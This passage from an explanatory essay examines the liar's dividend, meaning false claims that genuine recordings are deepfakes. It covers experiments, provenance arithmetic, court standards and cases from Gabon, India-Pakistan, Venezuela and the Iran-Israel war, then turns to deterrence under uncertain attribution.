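The gap is very large, but the deepfake claim may have helped the politicians, or the apology may have hurt them by confirming the allegation of drunkenness. The experiment cannot separate these effects because it had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Participants' ratings of the video itself are better evidence. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), the deepfake claim raised the average rating from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other. An average of 4.12 means that participants were more or less undecided about a genuine recording. This doubt explained only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings, however, so most of the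 difference arose in some other way.

Grohmann and colleagues collected their data in early 2024, which also predates the video generators of 2026. Their participants could not vote for either politician and had probably never heard of them. This removes party loyalty from the result, but it also makes the participants unlike the people politicians usually want to persuade.

### Labels, warnings and false fact-checks

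Someone other than the politician in a video can also call it fake. In the Netherlands, Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 adults a genuine clip of Frans Timmermans, the European Commissioner in charge of the EU's climate programme, arguing for common action. Some participants then read an invented fact-check, which said either that the clip contained inaccurate claims or that the climate lobby had used AI to put words in Timmermans's mouth.

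Both accusations made the clip less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the milder one, but it reduced the clip's credibility about as much. An accusation can apparently raise suspicion about a recording even when people doubt the accuser. The effect was strongest among people who considered climate change urgent, probably because the others already had little trust in the clip. Support for the climate programme did not change.

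The size of the effect is uncertain. Two groups' ratings of the clip differed significantly before either group had seen an accusation, so chance could also explain some of the other differences.

Accurate labels can have side effects too. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about fifty short clips of Joe Biden, each correctly labelled as real or a deepfake. Asked afterwards about the statements, participants remembered 93.8% of the fake ones as fake but only 84.2% of the real ones as real, mistaking about one real statement in six for a fake. This could happen if participants called a statement fake whenever they could not remember its label. Tenhundfeld and colleagues also cite work by Ternovski, who found that general warnings about deepfakes led participants to assume that every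 video was fake.

Labels affect unlabelled material as well. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research on the "implied truth effect", in which people give more credit to items without a warning when other items carry one, even after researchers have explained how the labels work. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), which examines how platforms label synthetic media under EU law, cites some studies in which labels helped people recognise AI material and others in which labels made people doubt true claims that came with AI images. An "AI" label describes how a picture was made, but many readers seem to treat it as a judgment on whether the accompanying claim is true. Labels may not change much beyond that judgment. In a nationally representative survey, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels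 made content seem less accurate but did not shift opinions on policy, which matches the Dutch result.

In experiments, researchers choose the accusation and know that the recording is genuine. To see what people do unprompted, Twomey and colleagues (2023) analysed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation was people claiming that real media were deepfakes. Some users believed that world leaders were dead and that deepfakes had replaced them, four years before the same rumour spread about Netanyahu. Hameleers and Marquart describe a typical case from that spring, in which supporters of Ukraine called Vladimir Putin a hologram because his hand seemed to glitch as it moved towards a microphone in a genuine video.

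Social media users do not always accept a politician's claim that real evidence is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on two disputed recordings from Sudan. When a politician called an authentic recording AI-generated, most commenters rejected the excuse. The other recording was AI-generated, and people generally distrusted it, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Far more attacked the person who had posted it, and many defended the general it targeted. Political loyalty led many commenters to the right answer, but it could as easily have led them to reject a genuine recording.

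### Doubt as an inference

It can be reasonable to doubt a genuine clip. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the liar's dividend as an inference from incomplete evidence. For example, if 100 clips that damage politicians are in circulation and 10 of them are fake, someone who cannot tell them apart should give any one clip a 10% chance of being fake.

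Suppose that cameras start attaching signed provenance records, that 90% of the genuine clips carry one, and that forgers cannot obtain a valid signature.

1. Of the 90 genuine clips, 81 are signed and 9 are not.
2. All 10 fakes are unsigned.
3. The unsigned clips therefore number 19, of which 10 are fake.

An unsigned clip now has a chance of 10 in 19, or about 53%, of being fake. In general, if f is the share of clips that are fake and s is the share of genuine clips that carry a signature:

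P(fake | unsigned) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

| Genuine clips with a signed record | Genuine clips without one | Fakes | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

The unsigned clips are the same in every row. They become less credible because other people's cameras have started signing genuine clips, and most of the drop comes late, when signing is nearly universal. This is the reverse of the implied truth effect, in which unlabelled clips look more trustworthy when platforms label fakes.

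People who cannot provide a signed clip are at a disadvantage. A bystander's phone may be too old to sign clips, or a witness may have received the clip through a messaging service that removed the record of its origin. A whistleblower may delete that record because it could help an employer find out who filmed the clip. If one of these people records a politician, the politician can truthfully say that most unsigned clips are fake.

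The best answer to the politician is that 53% is the wrong figure for that witness. It applies to an unsigned clip drawn at random from all 100, but viewers usually know something about where a clip came from. If hardly anyone in a war zone owns a phone that signs its recordings, s is close to zero for clips from there, and an unsigned one is still only 10% likely to be fake. A missing signature is suspicious only when the person filming would normally have produced one. A viewer scrolling through a social network is unlikely to reason this carefully.

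The same arithmetic applies to the denial itself. Suppose 10 of 100 clips are fake and everyone shown in a fake denies it. If only one in ten of the people in genuine clips also denies it, there are 10 true denials and 9 false ones, so a denied clip is about 53% likely to be fake. If everyone in a genuine clip denies it too, a denial gives viewers no information and the chance goes back to 10%. A liar therefore benefits from the honesty of politicians who admit to what they did, and should benefit less as more of them lie. The experiments tested only a single denial, so they cannot show whether voters learn to discount the excuse in this way.

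The model may also explain why denials did little to discredit video in 2021. If viewers thought only 1 damaging video in 100 was fake, and one in ten guilty politicians lied, a denial would raise the chance of a fake to only about 9%. Better generators make viewers expect more fakes, which makes the same denial more persuasive. Schiff and colleagues did not ask participants how common they thought fakes were, so this remains a conjecture. It also assumes that people are trying to work out the truth, which party loyalists may not be.

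### Synthetic doubt in court

Judges, unlike voters, have to decide what to do with a disputed recording. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) discusses this problem for the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other mass atrocities. Dashti uses "synthetic doubt" to mean an objection that digital evidence may be AI-generated or altered. For example, a commander might say that somebody cloned his voice, or a government might say that pictures of abused prisoners are fabricated.

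Objecting that real evidence is fake can help the accused even if the judges eventually reject the claim, because the objection takes almost no effort to make but a great deal to answer. The other side may need the original file, the phone that recorded it, the platform's records and an expert witness. If judges demanded such proof for every exhibit, they would lose much genuine evidence from war zones. But if they ignored every objection made without proof of forgery, a defendant who could not afford an expert would have no way to challenge evidence that really was forged.

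Dashti proposes three stages:

1. The party that submits the recording shows where it came from and gives basic grounds for thinking it authentic.
2. The party that objects gives a specific reason to doubt this recording. Saying that anything could be a deepfake is not enough.
3. The judges order as much further examination as the objection warrants.

The second stage is the most contentious because the court's statute forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused. Dashti replies that the accused only has to give a reason for a closer look, not prove that the recording is fake. The prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the judges may convict on other evidence even if they find a video unreliable.

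A harder problem is that specific reasons to doubt a video are easy to find. Sceptics of Netanyahu's café video pointed to the coffee, the pocket and the stains, and they were wrong about all three. A defence lawyer could make a similar list for almost any compressed video. The second stage would therefore stop the laziest objections, but judges would still need technical help to decide which of the others deserved an expensive examination.

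Dashti concludes, consistent with the arithmetic on signatures, that a missing provenance record cannot be a reason to reject evidence that victims, witnesses or journalists collected with ordinary devices. A careful record of who has held a file since investigators obtained it does not prove the file is authentic either, because it may have been synthetic when it was first uploaded. He also treats detector results as one piece of evidence among several. He tests the proposal on hypothetical cases because the court's judges have not yet ruled on a deepfake objection. They have, however, relied on social media videos since at least 2017, when they issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli.

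### Macron and the riot images

Outside a courtroom, nobody can require a politician who calls images fake to say which ones he means. Riots broke out in France on 17 October 2026, and some foreign leaders blamed immigration and Islamic extremism. Four days later in Doha, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign politicians of spreading AI-generated images and false accounts of the unrest. Boero (2026), in *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées*, reports that Macron spoke of "scenes that never happened" and criticised Donald Trump directly. Macron did not identify the images, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*.

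At least one such image existed. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026), published the same day, examined a widely shared picture of a couple in their underwear. A week later, Theodosiou's *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (2026) reached the same conclusion with the help of detectors. Macron may have had this picture in mind, but he did not say so.

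His remark is not a clear case of the liar's dividend, because he did not deny any particular recording and he was right that fakes were circulating. But its form is very close to that of Dastis's answer about Catalonia, on which Schiff and colleagues based their appeal to uncertainty. A listener could think he meant the couple in their underwear, genuine footage of burning streets, or both. Because he named no image, his claim could not be verified and would fail Dashti's second stage.

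Macron also left open who had made the images. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026) reports that he saw no direct foreign interference in the riots themselves. He complained instead about politicians who had misrepresented events.

### What surveys cannot show about governments

Participants in these experiments read one denial, answer a few survey questions and are paid or entered in a raffle. Officials who receive a disputed recording of a foreign leader can ask an intelligence service whether the leader was in the room, or have an analyst examine the file, though perhaps not before they have to act. They also discuss the recording with colleagues, and a mistake can have serious consequences. The results could overstate how easily a denial would sway officials, who have better information, or understate it, because officials also have careers and alliances to protect.

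A government also faces a different question from the participants in most of the experiments, who said how much they liked a politician or believed a clip. It has to decide whether to protest, impose sanctions or do nothing. The Dutch participants trusted the clip less without changing their minds about climate policy, which shows that doubt does not automatically change a decision. Survey experiments on retaliation are closer to a government's situation because participants answer questions about the decision itself.

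A foreign government may also accept a denial that it does not believe. If an ally's general is recorded ordering an illegal attack, officials may say the recording could be a deepfake to put off a quarrel, even if they are privately certain it is genuine. A hostile government may reject a true denial because it wants a confrontation. A survey that measures whether people are persuaded cannot detect either behaviour. Researchers would need records of what officials knew and said to one another at the time, which governments seldom release until decades later.

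## Disputed recordings in a coup attempt and in international crises

Writers on deepfakes often say that a suspected fake video helped to cause the January 2019 coup attempt in Gabon, but the soldiers' own words suggest that they thought the video was genuine. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in Saudi Arabia in October 2018 and stayed abroad for months. On 31 December he gave his customary New Year address on video, and some viewers called it a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the national radio station. Because they probably did not act on a belief that the video was fake, the case does not show what armed people do about a recording they distrust, which survey experiments cannot show either.

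### The New Year address in Gabon

Bongo's government had given people good reason to be suspicious. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the "Deepfake" Video* (2019) reports that officials released only a few pictures and a silent film that autumn. The vice president acknowledged Bongo's stroke on 9 December, and by then some people thought Bongo was dead. The constitution required an election within 60 days if a president became unfit to rule, so critics thought the ruling party was stalling.

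Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, called the New Year video a deepfake because Bongo's face hardly moved and his eyes were out of sync with his jaw. Other critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who also accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, thought the man on screen was the president and that the stroke explained the changes.

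The first expert opinions appeared in March 2019, two months too late to influence the soldiers. Hany Farid told Mother Jones that Bongo looked and spoke differently than in his earlier videos, but he would not give a definite verdict. Deeptrace Labs, which made detection software, thought the video was not a deepfake but was equally cautious. Comparing Bongo with his older videos is unreliable because a stroke can change both face and speech. According to MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves*, later forensic analysis never found any alteration. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

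The plotters took the radio station at about 5 a.m. GMT on 7 January. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, was an officer in the Republican Guard, a force that normally keeps the regime in power. He said that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, in DW's translation. Financial Afrik's *Gabon coup d'Etat en cours minute après minute* (2019) prints the whole statement in French. Ondo Obiang accused the ruling circle of "manipulation" and "theatricality". He explained that they had put on show a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties, though the two words alone could be mistaken for a claim that the video was doctored. He also accused the ruling circle of having young people murdered after the 2016 election, and senior officers of looking after themselves.

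He never called the video fake, though the claim would have helped him, because a government would presumably forge its president's speech only if he couldn't give it himself. His failure to make the claim is fairly good evidence that he believed the video showed the real Bongo.

The coup attempt failed within hours. Security forces stormed the station, killed two of the plotters, and by 12:30 GMT had found Ondo Obiang hiding under a bed. Egmont Institute's *Tensions running high in Gabon* describes a small group of junior officers who had no control over the Guard's weapons and no support among senior commanders. About 300 people gathered outside the broadcaster before the police dispersed them. Some early reports wrongly claimed that the army had taken over the capital. Such a report could have mattered more than the video if it had persuaded wavering units to join the coup.

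Ondo Obiang gave his reasons again at his trial in June 2021, with no invited journalists in the room. A prisoners' support group relayed his testimony, and Nyamangoy Botounou's *Affaire Kelly Ondo Obiang* (2021) reports that he began with the aftermath of the president's stroke. Daily Monitor's *Three soldiers behind Gabon's failed 2019 coup jailed for 15 years* reports that the court acquitted six of his co-defendants. International IDEA's *Gabon* (2025) notes that the government amnestied the plotters in August 2025, two years after another coup removed Bongo.

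The plotters cited the address as a reason to act, and it may also have determined when they acted. Internet Without Borders, the digital rights group that brought the deepfake question to international attention, fairly calls the video one of the triggers. But the address damaged Bongo because it showed his condition, and the plotters' statement does not support the widespread claim that suspicion of AI helped bring on the coup.

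### The Pakistani spokesman's false admission

The disputed video in the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was a fake. Gunmen had killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought until 10 May. On 8 May Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, Pakistan's chief military spokesman, gave a news conference. Soon afterwards, Indian accounts on X spread a video in which he appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets.

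Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* transcribes the speech, in which the fake Chaudhry also regrets the loss of soldiers, says that Pakistan does not believe in war and asks its neighbours to choose dialogue. The television channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of it as confirmation of the losses. The Times of India, The Statesman and the Free Press Journal reported the same. The Times of India later rewrote its story under a new headline, and the others took theirs down.

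The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* called the clip a deepfake on the day it appeared, and BOOM in India did so the next day. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, thought the forger had used footage from that day's conference, but Alt News traced it to one on 27 December 2024, where the journalists sat in the same order and wore the same clothes as in the clip. A detector rated the audio 99% likely to be AI-generated and the visuals only 3%. The low score for the visuals is consistent with the forger having changed little besides the mouth, and a newsroom that tested only the visuals would have judged the clip genuine.

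Alt News noticed that the lips and words in the fake did not always match, but Nighat Dad, who founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, said the lip sync was nearly perfect (RNZ, 2025). She said only the dialect of Urdu and some words that Indians typically mispronounce gave it away. Those clues suggest that an Indian wrote or voiced the script, though voice-cloning software trained mostly on Indian speakers might make the same mistakes.

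India Today put the clip's reach at nearly 700,000 before the investigative group Bellingcat exposed it. Sagar and Mahajan (2025), in *The Digital Frontier*, treat this figure as shares, but it is more likely views. They also describe an earlier fake in which India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, seemed to apologise for the strikes. An Indian government fact-checking unit rejected the fake.

Nobody has publicly shown who made either clip. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) found coordinated campaigns on both sides and reports that pro-government Indian influencers openly called theirs "electronic warfare". The label shows how they saw their campaign, but not that they were taking military orders.

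Dad believed that the Chaudhry clip achieved its purpose of lowering Pakistani morale and exaggerating India's success. Khan (2025), in *The Information Crisis That Brought India and Pakistan to the Brink*, argues that propaganda during the crisis was strategic and that mainstream newsrooms helped to spread it. Both claims concern the public. The clip is documented to have led several large news organisations to misinform their audiences, some for hours at least, but there is no public evidence that it led an Indian or Pakistani commander to change an order.

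The video on X could plausibly have influenced politicians, but it is hard to say in which direction. Indians who thought that Pakistan had admitted its losses might have demanded more strikes, or felt that India had won and could stop. Pakistanis who believed the video might have wanted revenge. The fighting ended two days later, after the two armies' directors of military operations had spoken by telephone, so neither had to rely on the video to learn the other's position.

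Deepfakes continued to circulate after the ceasefire. Later in 2025 Pakistani users shared one in which India's army chief admitted to losing six jets and 250 soldiers, Dawn reports. Pakistan officially claimed to have shot down six Indian planes. A false confession is useful to a government's supporters because the other side, which has no reason to exaggerate its losses, seems to confirm the government's claim. By December, Deepfake Watch's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* was describing a coordinated campaign of such clips against India. One showed the head of India's air force criticising his government hours after an Indian pilot had died in a crash at the Dubai Air Show.

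### Venezuela and the boat strike

On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people. President Trump published a video of the strike and said that the boat was carrying drugs from Venezuela. That day Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, wrote that Marco Rubio had given Trump an AI video as proof.

Gizmodo's *Venezuela claims Trump's video of strike against suspected drug smugglers is AI* reports that Ñáñez apparently asked Google's Gemini about the video and posted its answer, which called AI generation "highly likely" but could not identify the tools used. The minister treated this answer as proof, calling the claim "thus proven". Grok's contradictory verdicts on the Netanyahu videos six months later showed that a chatbot can confidently list visual flaws in a genuine recording.

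Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, also told state television that the footage appeared to be AI-generated, but he soon dropped that claim.

| Date in September 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | The US strikes the boat. Ñáñez calls the video AI-generated. President Maduro accuses Washington of wanting Venezuela's oil and gas but does not address the strike directly. |
| 3 | Cabello condemns the strike as an "illegal massacre" and shows pictures of the destroyed boat. |
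| 4 | Two Venezuelan F-16s fly over a US Navy destroyer, and the US warns Venezuela not to interfere with its operations. |
| 11 | Cabello says the Americans "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and denies that the dead belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua. Venezuela deploys troops. |
| 15 | The US announces a second boat strike and again publishes video. |

The early entries draw on Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and Atlas News' *J006-VENEZUELA REACCIONES DIOSDADO CABELLO SOBRE LANCHA* (2025). The account of the flyover comes from a Reuters report quoted in Lead Stories' *Viral Video Of Venezuelan F-16 Was Published BEFORE U.S. Airstrike* (2025). Lead Stories found that a popular clip of a Venezuelan F-16 was older than both the strike and the flyover. Baird Maritime's *Targets of US boat strike were not from narco-terrorist gang* covers Cabello's later statement, and Human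 Rights Watch reproduces images from the second video.

Reporting from the victims' village, San Juan de Unare on Venezuela's north-eastern coast, was far stronger evidence about the strike than anything in the footage itself. Relatives and neighbours there confirmed to journalists from the Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo that 11 men had died. Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Relatives, friends confirm identities of Venezuelan men killed in US strike* adds that the families posted names, photographs and tributes online. The two governments' dispute then moved from whether the strike had happened to who the dead men were and whether killing them was lawful.

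Venezuela's armed forces acted as if the American threat was real, despite what Ñáñez had written. The flyover came two days after the strike, although it may have been a response to the American warships in the area rather than to the strike itself. The AI claim may have given Maduro an excuse to say little on the first evening. But he had other reasons to avoid a fight with the US Navy, so his caution does not show how much the excuse mattered.

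### False warnings among real ones

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and Iran responded with missiles. During the 12-day war, both countries issued real warnings to each other's civilians, and false warnings also circulated in both. A civilian who receives such a message may have only minutes to decide whether to leave home or enter a shelter.

The real warnings to Iranians were poor. The Israeli army's Persian-language account first told people to leave their homes on 15 June. *'Your Life is at Risk'* (Benson, 2025) quotes a security source who said that emptying parts of Tehran was meant to put pressure on the regime. A later warning covered a district with more than 300,000 people and three major hospitals, and residents were leaving on 17 June, according to The New Arab's *Iran's capital Tehran begins evacuation after Israel, Trump warnings* (2025). Amnesty International's *Urgent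 need to protect civilians amid unprecedented escalation in hostilities* says that some warnings came in the middle of the night or did not specify whether they meant the city of Tehran or the whole province of about 19 million people.

Rigot and Alimardani write that AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated alongside these, and that people struggled to tell which bombardment warnings were real. They cite no case of anyone leaving or staying because of a false alert. Thousands of people left Tehran, but the genuine warnings and Trump's public call to evacuate are enough to explain that.

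Iranians also had hardly any way to check. By 18 June the government had imposed a near-total internet blackout, so many people could not look at the Israeli account. State media told residents to carry on as usual. In *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) describe a man in Tehran's Sattar Khan district who messaged them when some connections returned on 21 June, saying that Israel had nothing to do with people like him. Days earlier, an Israeli strike there had killed the 23-year-old poet Parnia Abbasi and her family. His false sense of safety came from Iranian state news and Israeli talk of precision strikes, and not, as far as anyone knows, from a synthetic alert.

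Israelis also received false messages, but they could check them. Texts that appeared to come from the Home Front Command, the military body that issues air-raid alerts, told people to stay out of shelters. Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon report in *Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare* that Iran sent such alerts in Hebrew to thousands of phones, claiming that militants planned to attack people inside the shelters. According to The Jewish Chronicle, Israel's National Cyber Directorate told the public that the messages were fake and that genuine ones came only through the command's app and website, a hotline and the news media. Ynet's *Israel warns of fake calls posing as Home Front Command missile warning* reports that officials blamed Iran and its proxies for a wave of automated calls that seemed to come from the command's number.

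These texts needed no AI, since a forger only has to type a sentence and falsify the sender's name. They were also more dangerous than a false evacuation order, because staying out of a shelter during a missile attack can be fatal, whereas leaving home unnecessarily means a lost night's sleep and the risks of the road. For the same reason, a resident who thinks an evacuation warning has only a small chance of being genuine may still be wise to leave.

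Other false warnings spread on social media. On 17 June a user on X posted what he said was an Iranian broadcast telling all Israelis to flee. Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, found that the footage was 2023 video of Hamas rocket attacks, unrelated to any Iranian broadcast. Six days later Iran issued a real evacuation warning for Ramat Gan, a suburb of Tel Aviv, with a map of the target zone (Shafaq News, *Iran issues evacuation warning ahead of planned strike in Tel Aviv suburb*, 2025). Someone who had learned that the first warning was a hoax had a reason to doubt the second. Such doubt is perhaps the most plausible way for false warnings to kill people, and one of the hardest to document, because nobody records why a victim stayed at home.

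### The video from Evin prison

One recording from the same war was nearly part of a military operation. Hours before Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison on 23 June, posts in Persian hinted at the attack and urged Iranians to come and free the prisoners. Just after the bombs fell, a video appeared that seemed to show a neat explosion at the prison gate, and Israel's foreign minister shared it.

The bombing was real but the video was probably AI-generated, according to the forensic analysis that Alimardani and Gregory describe. The video reused still pictures of the gate from an article published in 2021. News organisations including the BBC, Sky News and The New York Times at first treated it as genuine.

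Myers and colleagues cite researchers who attributed the posts and the video to an Israeli operation. The timing is the best evidence, because anyone could have faked an explosion after the attack, but only somebody who knew the plan, or guessed very well, could have advertised it beforehand. The Israeli military declined to answer questions about psychological operations.

The video misled the public about the attack's outcome. Israel's bombs killed visitors, residents and prisoners, and advocates reported that the authorities moved surviving prisoners to harsher conditions elsewhere. The posts may have been meant to draw a crowd to the gates, but nobody has documented that they did.

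### What commanders can check for themselves

These cases give little support to the fear that a fake clip will start or widen a war. Senior commanders have radar, intercepted communications, reports from their own units and, in India and Pakistan, a telephone line to the other side. They also know facts that outside experts cannot determine. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media released a video of an apparent Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. Some advanced detectors found signs of generative AI in it, while BBC Verify and Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. The disagreement mattered to journalists, but Israel's air force knew whether it had bombed the street, and other evidence had already confirmed the strike and the casualties.

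Commanders know less about the enemy's losses than about their own. Iranian officials and media claimed for weeks that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighters, partly based on AI-generated pictures of wreckage. Israel, which could count its own planes, denied losing any. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that Iranian state television withdrew the claim only on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation". An Iranian officer who believed the pictures might have overrated his air defences, although there is no evidence that this happened.

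The argument that decision-makers have better sources than a public recording also applies only to those who do. Ondo Obiang was a 26-year-old lieutenant, and the broadcast may have been his best information about Bongo's health. Ministers have intelligence reports, but they also answer to voters who have seen only the clip. Governments rarely release records of their deliberations, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that disputed recordings don't affect their decisions. Myers and colleagues note that the effects of such operations are hard to measure.

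Fact-checkers exposed the false Chaudhry in less than a day, but an officer responding to a missile launch has only minutes. He would also be unlikely to look for guidance on X. A forged order would be more dangerous if it reached him by his usual telephone line or messaging app, which ordinarily protects him from rumours. The impostor who left voicemails in Rubio's voice tried something similar with foreign ministers.

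## Accusing or retaliating when the culprit is uncertain

Governments that suspect a foreign state of an impersonation seldom get proof, so they have to decide whether the evidence they have is good enough to act on. How good it must be depends mainly on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that somebody has cloned a defence minister's voice to trick a foreign colleague, and the minister's government is considering sanctions against the state it suspects. It expects sanctions on the guilty state to bring a gain of 1, mostly by discouraging further calls. Sanctions on an innocent state would bring a loss of 4 through lost trade, counter-sanctions and damaged credibility. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, sanctions pay only when

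p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

which holds when p is above 80%. In general, the threshold is the loss from punishing an innocent state, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from punishing a guilty one. A formal protest might cost as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right, which gives a threshold of 50%. A missile strike might do 20 times as much harm against an innocent country as good against a guilty one, which gives about 95%. The same evidence can therefore justify a protest but not a strike.

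The government also has to estimate p. Suppose motive and past behaviour suggest a 60% chance that the suspect is guilty. The intelligence service then obtains a recording of one of the suspect state's officers talking about the call. It estimates that it had a 30% chance of getting such a recording if the suspect is guilty and a 10% chance if the suspect is innocent, since officers gossip about other people's operations. The recording is therefore three times as likely if the suspect is guilty.

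1. A probability of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.
2. The recording multiplies the odds by 3, to 4.5 to 1.
3. Converted back, this is 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%, which is just enough for sanctions.

But anyone who wanted to frame the suspect could have cloned the officer's voice too. If this possibility raises the chance of getting such a recording when the suspect is innocent from 10% to 20%, the recording is only 1.5 times as likely under guilt as under innocence. The odds of guilt then rise only to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. The recording may still be genuine and the suspect is still probably guilty, but that probability is too low to justify sanctions. The service can restore some of the recording's weight as evidence by showing that a forger could not easily have planted it, for instance because it came from a tap on the suspect's own phone network and not from an anonymous sender.

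### Why better detection can invite attacks

This example assumed the 60%. In practice, that figure depends on how often each potential culprit attacks, and potential culprits attack more when they expect somebody else to get the blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game between one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender then sees a signal representing everything it knows about the incident, such as the target, the servers and the style of the code. It uses this signal to estimate how likely each attacker is to be guilty, and retaliates against any whose probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y.

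Here y is the benefit of punishing the guilty party, scaled so that hitting an innocent one adds a cost of 1. With y = 0.2, a correct reprisal gains 0.2 and a mistaken one loses 0.8 (0.2 − 1), so the threshold is again 80%. An attacker attacks if its gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises its chance of punishment. Only the increase matters, because the defender may punish it by mistake even if it does nothing.

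The defender can make three kinds of mistake:

- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database. The "hackers" were working for the Michigan Democratic Party, which had hired them to simulate an attack.
- **Detection failure.** For more than a year, Iran blamed its failing centrifuges on faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage, when the cause was Stuxnet.
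- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the US attributed intrusions into its military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic came from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The model's main finding is that attackers affect one another even if they never cooperate. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and the others less, so the others attack more too. For the same reason, an attacker planning a false flag does best to imitate a state that already has a bad reputation. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender who concentrates on its one or two worst rivals makes it easier for the others to attack.

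In the model, attacks always fall when the defender has fewer false alarms, or when it detects additional attacks and correctly identifies the perpetrators. Deterrence is also stronger when the defender misses an attack than when it detects the attack but can't attribute it to the right attacker, because unclear cases make the clear ones less convincing.

Other improvements can backfire. In one example Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The first and last rows of the table give the example's two equilibria, and the middle rows show the steps between them.

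| Stage | Israel attacks | Saudi Arabia attacks | Chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | Chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 80% of opportunities | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Iran detects more, nobody has reacted | 80% | 50% | 76% | 38% |
| Saudi Arabia no longer fears punishment | 80% | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| Israel no longer fears it either | 100% | 100% | 67% | 50% |

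Iran detects more attacks than before but never retaliates, and both rivals attack whenever they can. A government that buys a good detector for cloned voices could have a similar problem. It would detect more impersonations without learning who was behind them, and the new cases could obscure a pattern that used to point clearly to one state.

In the second example, which has a single attacker, the US learns to recognise a snippet of code that only North Korea uses. Finding the snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but not finding it counts in North Korea's favour and makes the US less willing to retaliate. As a result, the chance that North Korea attacks rises from 1 in 4 to 1 in 3. Unsigned video clips similarly become less credible once most cameras sign their recordings.

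These examples show that better information can weaken deterrence, but not that it often does, since the numbers were chosen to produce the effect. The model also assumes that attackers know how good the defender's detection is. If the defender can keep an improvement secret, the improvement can only help.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, a defender deters more attacks if it can commit in advance to retaliating more often than it would want to after an attack. But it should not retaliate more after every signal, and after very ambiguous ones it may do better to retaliate less. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, a plain-language article by the same three researchers, advises governments to respond aggressively when they have the right information and to accept that they cannot deter or answer every attack. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, calls effective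 cyber deterrence primarily a question of political resolve. In the model, resolve does reduce attacks, but only because the defender's signals contain some information about who is guilty.

Giving a government a milder way to punish has mixed effects. It helps when the government would otherwise do nothing, as in the cloned minister case at 69% confidence. But it may also lead an unsure government to protest where it would previously have imposed sanctions, and attackers who expect this have less to fear.

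### When accusing is worse than keeping quiet

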